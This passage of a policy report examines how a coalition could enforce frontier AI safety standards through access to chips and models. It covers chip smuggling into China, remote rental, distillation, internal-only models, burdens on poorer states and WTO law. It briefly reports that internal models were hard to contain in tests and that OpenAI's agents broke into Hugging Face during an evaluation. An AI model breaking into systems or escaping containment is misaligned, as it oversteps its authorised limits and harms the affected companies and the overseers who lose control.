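Nigeria, which left the grey list in October 2025, may be an example of compliance on paper. According to a Lancaster University policy brief, investigations and prosecutions there have not led to a matching number of convictions. A low crime rate wouldn't explain that gap. *Beyond Symbolic Compliance*, a conference paper on rules that make companies reveal their real owners, compares Nigeria with South Africa and the United Kingdom. It attributes compliance on paper to conflicts of interest at every stage, from setting the standards to prosecuting offenders, so the problem is not limited to poor countries.

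An AI regulator would be easier to fake than a financial one. A government could pass a licensing law, hire ten officials and approve every model that developers submit. Foreign reviewers would see a law, a staffed office and licences, but they have no agreed test for whether the licensed models are safe.

Faking compliance could also save a lot of money. The hypothetical mid-sized state in the last section would spend $1.5 billion a year on real compliance. Suppose a sham regulator costs $50 million, and losing access to a coalition that controls everything the state needs would cost $6 billion a year. The sham is then cheaper unless the coalition has at least a 24 percent chance of both detecting it and cutting the state off.

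The proposed remedy is to audit enforcement as well as laws. FATF does this with its effectiveness ratings, and the IAIO would do it for AI, but no international body does it for frontier AI yet. Reviewers could pick licence files at random and ask for the test results behind them. They could also pose as customers, as researchers have done with banks, to see whether a cloud company checks their identity before renting them thousands of chips. These checks would expose a regulator that does nothing, but could miss one that makes an exception for a single favoured laboratory.

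### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the best available test of whether a coalition could keep chips from a country that wants them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total, and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

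Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers in China sold banned chips and how many each one sold, which gave 700,000. Epoch AI gave the first method more weight when it combined the results.

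Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have already found. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the missing chips, so the estimate would fall a lot if either turned out to be exaggerated. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. But Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

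Customs records are another way to check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade records can differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and in the direction smuggling would produce.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) puts the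 scheme at $2.5 billion and notes that the company's co-founder denies the charges. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, though prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the scheme's chips arrived there.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a smuggling case involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They described an Nvidia manager as the "central figure". American authorities have also arrested the owner of a California company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Several of the accused worked for the companies that made the chips or servers. If the charges are true, a coalition can't rely on sellers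 alone to check where their products go.

Public records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together, the shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1 percent of the value in the Super Micro case.

Export controls still hurt buyers who get around them. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the buyer can't count on getting more. But smuggling weakens the threat of exclusion. If smuggling let the mid-sized state replace 50 percent of what it lost instead of 40 percent, the coalition would need to control 60 percent of the state's access instead of 50 percent.

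One remedy is to check where chips are. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 8 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 800 kilometres from the server. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to a server in Singapore in that time, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

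Location checks could help settle cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A location check could show whether the other 50,000 or so were running in China. Chips in storage wouldn't respond to the check, but inspectors would know which ones to look for.

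Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, but customers can choose whether to install it. Members of Congress introduced a bill in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. A requirement would be easiest to apply to new chips and hardest to apply to chips that smugglers have already sold.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can use chips in another country without moving them. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. Location checks would not have detected this use, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

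At that time, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute the Chinese companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres and chip exporters must find out who owns their customers. The rule also requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and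 Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for those five countries if the exporter reports the sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chinese companies were rushing to secure computing power overseas before the rule came out, according to *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently to know whether it works.

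The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to buy chips. This comes close to judging countries by how well they enforce AI rules, though the purpose is to keep computing power from rivals. A coalition could make the same threat to countries that let developers train unlicensed models.

To enforce safety rules, cloud companies would need to check what their customers do as well as who they are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records of large users, verify their identities and cut off those that break the rules. According to the paper, a cloud company can probably tell from the data it already collects whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much computing power it is using. But the company can't tell whether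 the customer ran a particular safety test unless it has access to the customer's code and data.

Customers may also try to hide what they are doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer that one company turns away can divide its work among several others, so the companies would have to share information.

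Governments have only partly tried customer checks. A 2023 US executive order was meant to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. A June 2026 bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs something like compulsory customer checks just to see how companies get around its existing rules.

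### Copying a model

A coalition can refuse to sell a model to a country, but it can't stop people there from downloading an open-weight one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

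If those lags hold, a country that loses access to closed models could replace them with free open-weight models of similar ability within three to seven months. Few governments would spend years building a regulator to avoid a penalty that short. The country would still be behind, since closed models would have improved by then, and it would need advanced chips to run the largest open-weight models for many users.

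Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so any safety condition has to apply before then. The EU's AI Act formally does this, because its exceptions for open-source developers don't cover models with systemic risk. But a foreign developer that earns nothing in Europe has little to lose by ignoring the Act.

A coalition could also forbid companies in its own countries from running uncertified models. Some governments, including Australia's, have banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from official devices, but over data security rather than the dangers of frontier AI. Under a wider ban, the developer of an uncertified model would lose business customers, but the ban wouldn't stop a criminal who already had a copy of the model.

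Distillation lets a developer copy some of a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models.

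An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, cutting off access to American models would also slow progress on the open-weight models that replace them, so the penalty would grow over time. The penalty would stay small if Chinese developers would have made most of the same progress without distillation.

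To prevent distillation, AI companies have to know who their customers are and notice when a customer collects a model's answers on a large scale. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners in countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. But when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic still had no way to check each user's nationality in real time. A customer in an approved country could also pass answers to a developer in an excluded one.

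### Moving to a laxer country

AI companies have threatened to leave strict jurisdictions more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said a few days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Meta withheld a model from the EU that year, citing unpredictable regulation. It gave up European users for that model but didn't move its laboratories.

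There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its training abroad to escape a safety law. This may be weak evidence about the future, because few such laws have been in force for long. Chinese companies' use of data centres in Malaysia suggests that developers will train abroad when a rule at home or in a supplier country restricts them. Heim and colleagues warn that checks by cloud companies will drive AI work to laxer countries unless many governments require them.

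Governments can reduce this risk by basing rules on who owns a company instead of where it is located. The November chip rule counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. A coalition could similarly require any developer that sells in its markets to meet the safety standard everywhere it trains models. That requirement wouldn't reach founders who start a new company in a country with lax rules and never sell to the coalition's members.

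### Models that never go on sale

A ban on sales doesn't restrict a model that its developer doesn't plan to sell. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest ones safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

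Anthropic's point is supported by what happened that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hadn't bought anything, during an internal evaluation. A developer can also use an internal model to automate AI research, one of the four dangers on Amodei's list, and thieves can steal the model's weights whether or not it is on sale.

Conditions on sales could encourage developers to keep dangerous models to themselves. Suppose a model would be worth $5 billion a year in sales and another $3 billion in faster research for its developer. If the model fails a safety test, the coalition can block the sales, but the developer can still gain the $3 billion by running the model internally, where fewer outsiders can see what it does.

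A coalition still has some indirect influence over a developer that keeps a model for internal use, because the developer probably sells other models and needs more chips. The coalition could bar all of the company's products from its markets, or deny it new chips, unless the company also met safety rules for internal use. This would be a serious threat to a company with €4 billion of European sales, but a much weaker one to a developer that relies on government funding or already owns enough chips.

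Governments have barely begun to regulate how developers use their own models internally. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require a licence to run the model. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal testing. Six American companies voluntarily promised to strengthen their internal controls and hire auditors.

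These rules are also hard to check. Heim and colleagues want record-keeping to cover the computing power that companies use in their own data centres, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by supplying itself. But the company would then be reporting on itself. Meters built into chips could provide independent evidence, but they are years away. For now, outsiders depend heavily on employees for information, and California's law protects some of those who report catastrophic risks.

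Military models are even harder for an access regime to control. Trager and colleagues leave them out of the IAIO plan, and a military has no foreign sales to lose. It needs chips, but not an enormous number. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 20,000 chips could reach GCSP's suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 145 days. That many chips is about 3 percent of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. A leading model would probably need several times more computing power, but a state could still build one with a small fraction of the chips that evade controls.

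A coalition could sell chips only to countries that promise not to use them for military AI. It would struggle to enforce the promise, because a government can take over a civilian data centre and is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a military one. The United States and China already have the chips to build military models, so limiting those models would require an arms control agreement between the two countries.

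## What the burden on weaker states would be

A FATF listing costs poorer countries more than rich ones, and the money returns slowly after they leave the list. A frontier AI standard could have similar effects, even in countries where no developer can build a frontier model. Their governments would have to pay officials to administer the standard. If a country failed to meet it, its hospitals, banks and firms could lose access to foreign models and chips.

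### Who has paid in finance

Lagarda and Verastegui found that a grey listing reduces inflows about twice as much in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones, relative to the size of the economy.

| Fall around a listing, as a share of quarterly GDP | Emerging and developing economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Bank inflows | 2.09% | 0.90% |
| Capital inflows | 2.46% | 1.16% |

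A developing country that produces $40 billion a year would lose about $209 million of bank inflows in a quarter. The losses are larger in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, probably because their firms rely more on foreign banks. FATF has listed few advanced economies, so the estimates for them are less certain.

Poorer countries also end up on the list more often. *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021) cites Collin and colleagues' SWIFT study, which found listing rates as high as 40 percent among countries with a GDP per person below $20,000.

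Inflows recover only partly when a country leaves the FATF list. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank inflows fall by 1.25 percent of quarterly GDP when FATF publishes a listing, and rise by 0.76 percent when it removes the country. For bank and capital inflows, the rebound was between 40 and 70 percent of the fall. They think this is because banks need time and money to rebuild their relationships. A New York bank that had closed a Kenyan bank's account would have to vet it again, and might not expect to earn enough from the account to justify the work. Data on banking messages fit this explanation. After a listing, fewer foreign counterparties sent messages to the country's banks, and the number recovered only partly around the time of removal.

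The rest of the money may not be permanently lost. The estimate compares inflows within about a year of removal, so it would miss a slower recovery. Some money may also have returned while the country was still on the list, as Kida and Paetzold found, leaving less to return afterwards.

Aid and development loans may fall too. Morris and colleagues studied 173 countries between 2000 and 2019. From 2008 to 2015, a country's aid was lower by 1.1 percent of GDP while it was on the list than in its other years, and its debt to the World Bank was lower by 4.4 percent of GDP. For a $5 billion economy, the gap in aid would be $55 million a year. The gap was larger from 2016, and it was still about 3 percent of GDP two years after a country left the list, though the data for those years are limited.

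Morris and colleagues warn that these are only correlations. There is also reason to doubt the size of the gaps, because their method adjusts for permanent differences between countries and for the financial crisis years of 2007 and 2008, but not for other changes over time. Aid tends to shrink as a share of GDP when an economy grows, and in 2006 the World Bank began cancelling many poor countries' debts. Aid and debt would therefore look low in later years even if the listings had no effect. Still, donors may respond to a listing by adding controls or withdrawing money. U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* warns that this would hurt lower-income countries most, because they may depend on aid.

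### What de-risking does to people

In February 2015, a Californian bank that handled most of the transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the accounts of Somali money transfer companies. Somalis abroad were sending home roughly $1.3 billion a year at the time, and families who used the money for food and school fees had to find other ways to receive it. FATF had not listed Somalia, so the case shows how much harm de-risking can do, but not how often a listing causes it.

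Even when transfers continue, they can cost more. If the fee for sending $200 rises from $12 to $20, a family that receives one such transfer a month loses $96 a year.

Charities that work in poor or war-torn countries have similar trouble. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported difficulties with banks, most often delayed transfers. Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) reports that FATF changed its recommendation on freezing terrorist assets in June 2026 to protect humanitarian aid from the side effects of sanctions. Banks can still decide that a charity's payments to Yemen aren't worth the risk.

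Small banks are easy to drop because they bring in little income. If the Kenyan bank in the earlier example sent only 1,000 payments a year, the New York bank would earn $20,000 from it. Even before a listing, that wouldn't cover the $50,000 annual cost of checking the Kenyan bank.

Belize shows how severe the effects can be. The Caribbean's regional anti-money-laundering body publicly listed the country in 2013 and removed it in May 2014. Two years later, only two of Belize's nine banks still had correspondent banks that provided full services, according to the IMF. The listing was probably not the only reason, since some of the banks served offshore customers whom correspondents already distrusted.

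Compliance can also exclude people from financial services. A villager without an identity card, for example, can't open an account at a bank that has just started to require one. Smart Thinking's *FATF greylisting and financial inclusion* recommends making transitional arrangements for such people and comparing how many people have access to financial services before and after a country is listed.

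Governments have to pay for compliance as well. A country of 100,000 people needs an office to receive suspicious transaction reports, bank supervisors and trained prosecutors, just as a country of 50 million does. If the small country employs 30 officials at $40,000 each and spends $800,000 on software and training, it pays $2 million a year, or $20 per person. If the large country spends ten times as much, it pays 40 cents per person.

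Al-Jarani argues in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* that poor states can't spare the resources to apply FATF's rules and can't afford to be blacklisted either. He also doubts that the rules do much against terrorism, citing a study of 40 terrorist cells in Europe which found that three-quarters of their planned attacks cost less than $10,000. Payments that small are hard to pick out from millions of reports, especially for banks that can't afford the systems to analyse them.

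### FATF's 2024 reform

In October 2024, FATF changed its criteria for priority review to "relieve pressures on least developed countries" (FATF 2024), the UN's category for the poorest and most economically vulnerable states. It doubled the size threshold to $10 billion of broad money and stopped giving priority to high-income countries with two or fewer banks.

A least developed country now avoids active review even if it is above the $10 billion threshold, unless FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. FATF can then give it two years, instead of the usual one, to fix its problems before a possible listing. FATF expects the reform could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations.

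The grey list has since shrunk from 24 entries before the October 2025 Plenary to 18 after the October 2026 one, but not because of the reform. In October 2025 FATF (2025) removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa because they had completed their action plans. In February FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. In June FATF (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Algeria and Namibia. Four more countries left in October 2026.

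The reform applies only to the new round and doesn't release countries that FATF had already listed. FATF adopted the round's first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. As of that month's update, six of the 18 remaining entries were least developed countries, including Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen.

The reform may also protect poor countries less than FATF hopes. Kenya and Cameroon aren't on the UN's list of least developed countries, so they don't qualify for the special treatment. And FATF still publishes its evaluations, so a cautious bank can read a country's poor grades without waiting for a listing. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, says in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should also hold international financial centres to higher standards because they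 continue to help illicit money move around the world.

An AI coalition could copy the focus on the riskiest countries, but it would need a different threshold. A country with few bank deposits can't launder much money through its banks, but a poor country with cheap electricity could host a data centre large enough to train a frontier model. The number of advanced chips in a country would be a better guide to risk than its income or the size of its economy.

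### What a certificate would require

Most countries have no frontier developer to license. What they would need to do depends on how they use AI and whether they handle or host advanced chips. A certificate could reasonably require the following, with each row adding to the one above:

| What happens in the country | What its government would have to do |
|---|---|
| People and firms use foreign models | Collect reports of serious incidents and keep track of large chip imports |
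| Traders buy and resell advanced chips | Inspect shipments and license re-exports |
| Companies run large data centres | License the operators, check their customer records and visit the sites |
| Developers train frontier models | License the models and review their safety tests |

Even the lightest of these duties takes some skill. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, someone would have to recognise that it was an AI incident, preserve the evidence and contact the developer. A customs officer controlling re-exports would have to tell a server containing restricted chips from an ordinary one, and find out whether the buyer was real.

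*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* shows what rules the EU and 19 other jurisdictions already have for general-purpose AI. None of them hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. The paper covers four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had rules in at least three areas. Eleven had rules in all four, but only five of those had more than one rule in each. Only 22 percent of the rules were in binding law.

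About four in five of the institutions responsible for these rules had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. For example, a bank might report an AI failure to its financial supervisor because the supervisor already collects reports of computer failures. Relying on existing institutions saves a small state from setting up a new office, but a company that no existing regulator supervises may have nobody to report to.

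Almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in the study had the power to act on what they found. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction it covered legally required model developers to evaluate their models. That gap matters less in a country without frontier developers, but the weakness in incident reporting matters everywhere, because an incident can happen wherever people use a model.

The 20 jurisdictions are also wealthier or more influential than most, so many other governments probably have less capacity. Income isn't a perfect guide to capacity, though. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. But a government that can draft a demanding law may still lack the engineers to enforce it.

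### The cost of complying and the cost of exclusion

The hypothetical small economy that buys all its AI abroad would pay $30 million a year to comply. If a coalition that controlled all its access to AI cut it off, it would lose $1.6 billion a year after replacing what it could. Compliance would cost less than 2 percent as much as exclusion.

This makes the threat powerful, but only if the government can comply. Suppose it has the money but needs three years to hire and train its inspectors. If the coalition cuts it off during that time, the country loses $4.8 billion without getting its inspectors any sooner. Losing trade might even delay them by reducing the tax revenue that pays their salaries.

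Most people who lost access would have no influence over the regulator. A clinic might use a foreign model to read X-rays because the nearest radiologist is a day's drive away. If the model were cut off because customs officers failed to stop a chip smuggler, patients would wait longer for a diagnosis.

AI companies could also de-risk. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 because it couldn't tell which ones the government's order covered. A company might similarly leave a small country that was only under warning. If it earned $300,000 a year there and extra customer checks cost $400,000, leaving would save it money.

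Access to models might return faster than bank lending does after a listing, because a company only has to switch a model back on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a company that cancels a data centre because of an export ban may build it in another country and not come back.

### Easing the burden without opening a gap

The simplest remedy is to exempt countries that have no relevant activity. They would keep access to foreign models without building a regulator for data centres they don't have. But a developer could then train a model in an exempt country to avoid oversight. With 20,000 chips, it could reach GCSP's suggested threshold in 145 days. If the coalition reviewed exemptions once a year, the developer could finish training before the next review.

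The exemption would therefore have to end before a large shipment of chips arrived. Suppliers could refuse to send more than 1,000 advanced chips to an exempt country until its government had arranged oversight. A company might respond by putting 900 chips in each of 20 exempt countries, or 18,000 in all. Training one model across so many sites would be slower, but the coalition should still count all the chips that a company and its subsidiaries control, wherever they are. An exempt country would also need some control over re-exports, or smugglers could route chips through it.

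Trager and colleagues' plan would let a country ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf. A shared team could inspect data centres in a dozen countries that each have too little work for a full-time inspector. Small Pacific states already share aviation safety inspectors through a regional office.

The IAIO could find a violation but couldn't fine the operator or shut down its servers. The country would still need a law that let inspectors in, and officials willing to act on their findings. Without both, it would have the same problem as the evaluation bodies in the middle-power study.

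Foreign inspectors would also bring back the secrecy problem. An American developer that rented chips in Kenya would keep secrets on Kenyan servers, and the US government wouldn't want IAIO staff to see them. The IAIO could inspect the operator's customer records and chip use, and leave the developer's home regulator to check the model. If the developer's home country had no certificate, the data centre would have to turn the developer away, or nobody would test the developer's model.

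Technical help seems less risky because it doesn't relax any rule. Its record in aviation is mixed. Mexico's improvement may not have lasted, and Kyrgyzstan needed another decade to get its airlines off the EU's list. Training also helps only briefly if the new inspectors leave for better-paid jobs in the industry they inspect.

The Montreal Protocol's fund is a better model, because it paid much of the cost of switching chemicals. An AI fund could pay inspectors' salaries for ten years instead of running a two-week course. This wouldn't help if a government kept its inspectors idle to attract developers, so the coalition would need to audit the work the fund paid for.

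Longer deadlines would help a government that is trying to comply, but developers could take advantage of them. FATF can give a least developed country an extra year because the country's banks are unlikely to change much in that time. But the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so it would grow 16-fold during a two-year observation period. The coalition could limit the extra time to duties such as incident reporting. Even a poor country that wanted a large data centre would have to arrange oversight before the chips arrived.

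Morris and colleagues go further and question whether FATF still needs to grey-list countries that are already fixing their problems. They suggest a more supportive approach that avoids blame, like the one British aviation and pharmaceutical regulators have used with firms. For AI, a coalition could keep its warnings private while a country carried out an agreed plan, so that companies wouldn't abandon the country early. But data centre operators and chip sellers need to know which customers to check more closely, so the coalition could warn them about particular companies or shipments without publicly condemning the whole country.

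Finally, a coalition could guarantee access to countries that comply. Without a guarantee, a poor country might spend years building a regulator and then find that the chips had gone to a richer ally, or that a new president had changed the rules. The Biden administration's offer of extra chips for countries that aligned their security rules lasted only four months. A binding agreement with a notice period of several years would give poor countries a better reason to pay for inspectors.

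A government can promise to grant export licences, but it can't easily make a company sell, just as FATF can't make a bank keep an account open. The coalition could get around this by buying computing power and reserving some for small countries.

Guaranteeing countries a supply of chips could create a new gap in enforcement, because a large enough allowance could train a powerful model. A corrupt official could also sell a country's allowance to a foreign developer. It would be safer to guarantee access to finished models and modest amounts of rented compute, and to supply large numbers of chips only once inspectors could check how buyers used them. Some governments would reasonably object that this kept them dependent on foreign companies, since a country that only rents AI can lose it much faster than one that owns chips.

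## Whether trade law allows it

A country that lost access to a coalition's market could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to rules on how they treat one another's exports. A WTO panel would first ask whether the ban broke one of those rules and then whether an exception excused it. A coalition could probably defend a ban on a model that had failed a safety test, but it would have much more trouble defending a ban on a safe model from a country with a weak regulator.

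Trager and colleagues are more confident. In the appendix to their plan, they argue that trade restrictions on uncertified countries are compatible with WTO law on their face and would probably survive a challenge if they effectively reduced the risks from AI.

### Is AI a good or a service?

The WTO has one main agreement for goods and another for services. A chip is a good, and so is a car, even if an AI model helped design its brakes. But when someone in Tokyo uses a chatbot running in Santiago, no physical product crosses the border, so the chatbot looks more like a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that lawyers can't defend classifying generative AI in general as a good.

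Trager and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute whether trade law covers AI, since governments have made no specific commitments on it. They think it does, because WTO judges have applied old commitments to new technology. In a case against China, the judges held that China's commitment to let foreigners distribute sound recordings included recordings sold over the internet.

The classification matters because governments promised more on goods than on services:

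| Duty | Goods, such as chips and cars | Services, such as an online chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all trading partners equally | Yes | Yes, with some exemptions |
| Treat foreign products like domestic ones | Yes | Only in sectors the country has agreed to open |
| Don't ban or cap trade | Covers imports and exports | Covers foreign suppliers in sectors the country has agreed to open |
| Keep technical rules no stricter than necessary | Yes, under a separate agreement | Weaker rules, mostly in sectors the country has agreed to open |

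No country's list of open services mentions AI, but at least 77 countries have opened data processing, which might include chatbots. A panel could instead classify a chatbot that diagnoses skin cancer as a medical service, which a country may not have opened.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the separate agreement on technical rules, lets governments set safety requirements for products but encourages them to use international standards. *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) examines how those standards, and the agreement's requirement to notify other governments of new rules, could keep national AI regulations from diverging. Trager and colleagues also rely on this agreement to defend their plan, but it covers only goods, so it would do little to defend a ban on an online chatbot.

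### A safe chatbot from an uncertified country

Suppose Japan joins the coalition and Chile has no certificate because its AI regulator has too few engineers. A Chilean company sells a chatbot to Japanese firms. The company protects its model weights and reports incidents, and the chatbot has passed every test in the coalition's standard, but Japan still bars it because Chile has no certificate.

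Chile could point out that Japan still admits a South Korean chatbot with the same test results, because South Korea has a certificate. It could add that Japanese developers can sell chatbots that are no safer. If Japan has promised to open data processing to foreign suppliers, a complete ban also breaks that promise. Japan might reply that a chatbot nobody has properly overseen is a different kind of service. But the chatbots compete for the same customers, and a panel would look mainly at that.

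Japan would therefore probably need an exception. Both agreements let governments restrict trade where this is necessary to protect public morals or human life and health, and the services agreement adds public order. Trager and colleagues list four things that WTO judges consider when they decide whether a restriction is necessary:

- how important the interest is that the government wants to protect
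- how much the restriction helps to protect it
- how much the restriction limits trade
- whether the government could reasonably have used something less restrictive

A restriction that passes this test can still fail if a government uses it as disguised protectionism or applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with the same conditions. The United States lost on this point in both of the cases described next.

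### US–Gambling

In 2003, Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country with a large online betting industry, complained to the WTO that American laws kept its companies from taking bets over the internet. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its gambling market when it listed recreational services in its trade commitments, and that a complete ban on remote betting broke that promise.

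The judges accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and public order. They also overturned the panel's view that the United States should have consulted Antigua first. But the United States lost because it couldn't show that the ban applied equally to domestic companies. An American law on horse racing appeared to let them take remote bets.

A coalition could therefore ban an online service outright if the danger were serious enough, but each member would have to hold its own developers to the same rules. If the United States barred a Chilean chatbot today because Chile had no mandatory oversight, Chile could object that American developers face none either.

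### US–Shrimp

This case is the closest to the IAIO plan because it involved certifying countries. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, so American boats had to use nets with an escape hatch. A 1989 law also banned shrimp imports from countries without similar rules, unless fishing there posed little threat to turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the law was closely connected with saving turtles. It noted that American boats faced similar rules, and that the ban did not cover farmed shrimp or shrimp that small-scale fishers caught by traditional methods, even from uncertified countries. The judges recognised that the law was designed to influence other governments but did not treat that as a reason to reject it.

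They did reject the way the United States applied it. Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* explains that the government had required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The United States turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats came from an uncertified country. It gave some countries in the Americas three years to adapt but the Asian countries about four months, and it negotiated seriously with only some exporters. Countries that failed to get a certificate had no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal.

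The United States kept the law and changed the guidelines. It began to accept programmes that differed from its own but protected turtles about as well, and to admit shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets in uncertified countries. Malaysia challenged the new guidelines and lost in October 2001, though the judges expected the United States to keep trying to negotiate an agreement on turtles.

### Why it is harder to defend a ban on a whole country

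The Chilean chatbot is in the same position as the shrimp caught with safe nets. Suppose ten Chilean developers want to sell in Japan, and eight meet the standard. Japan could keep out the two dangerous models by testing each one, whereas the country-wide ban also keeps out the eight safe ones. Chile would argue that testing was a less restrictive alternative, and Japan would have to explain why it wasn't good enough.

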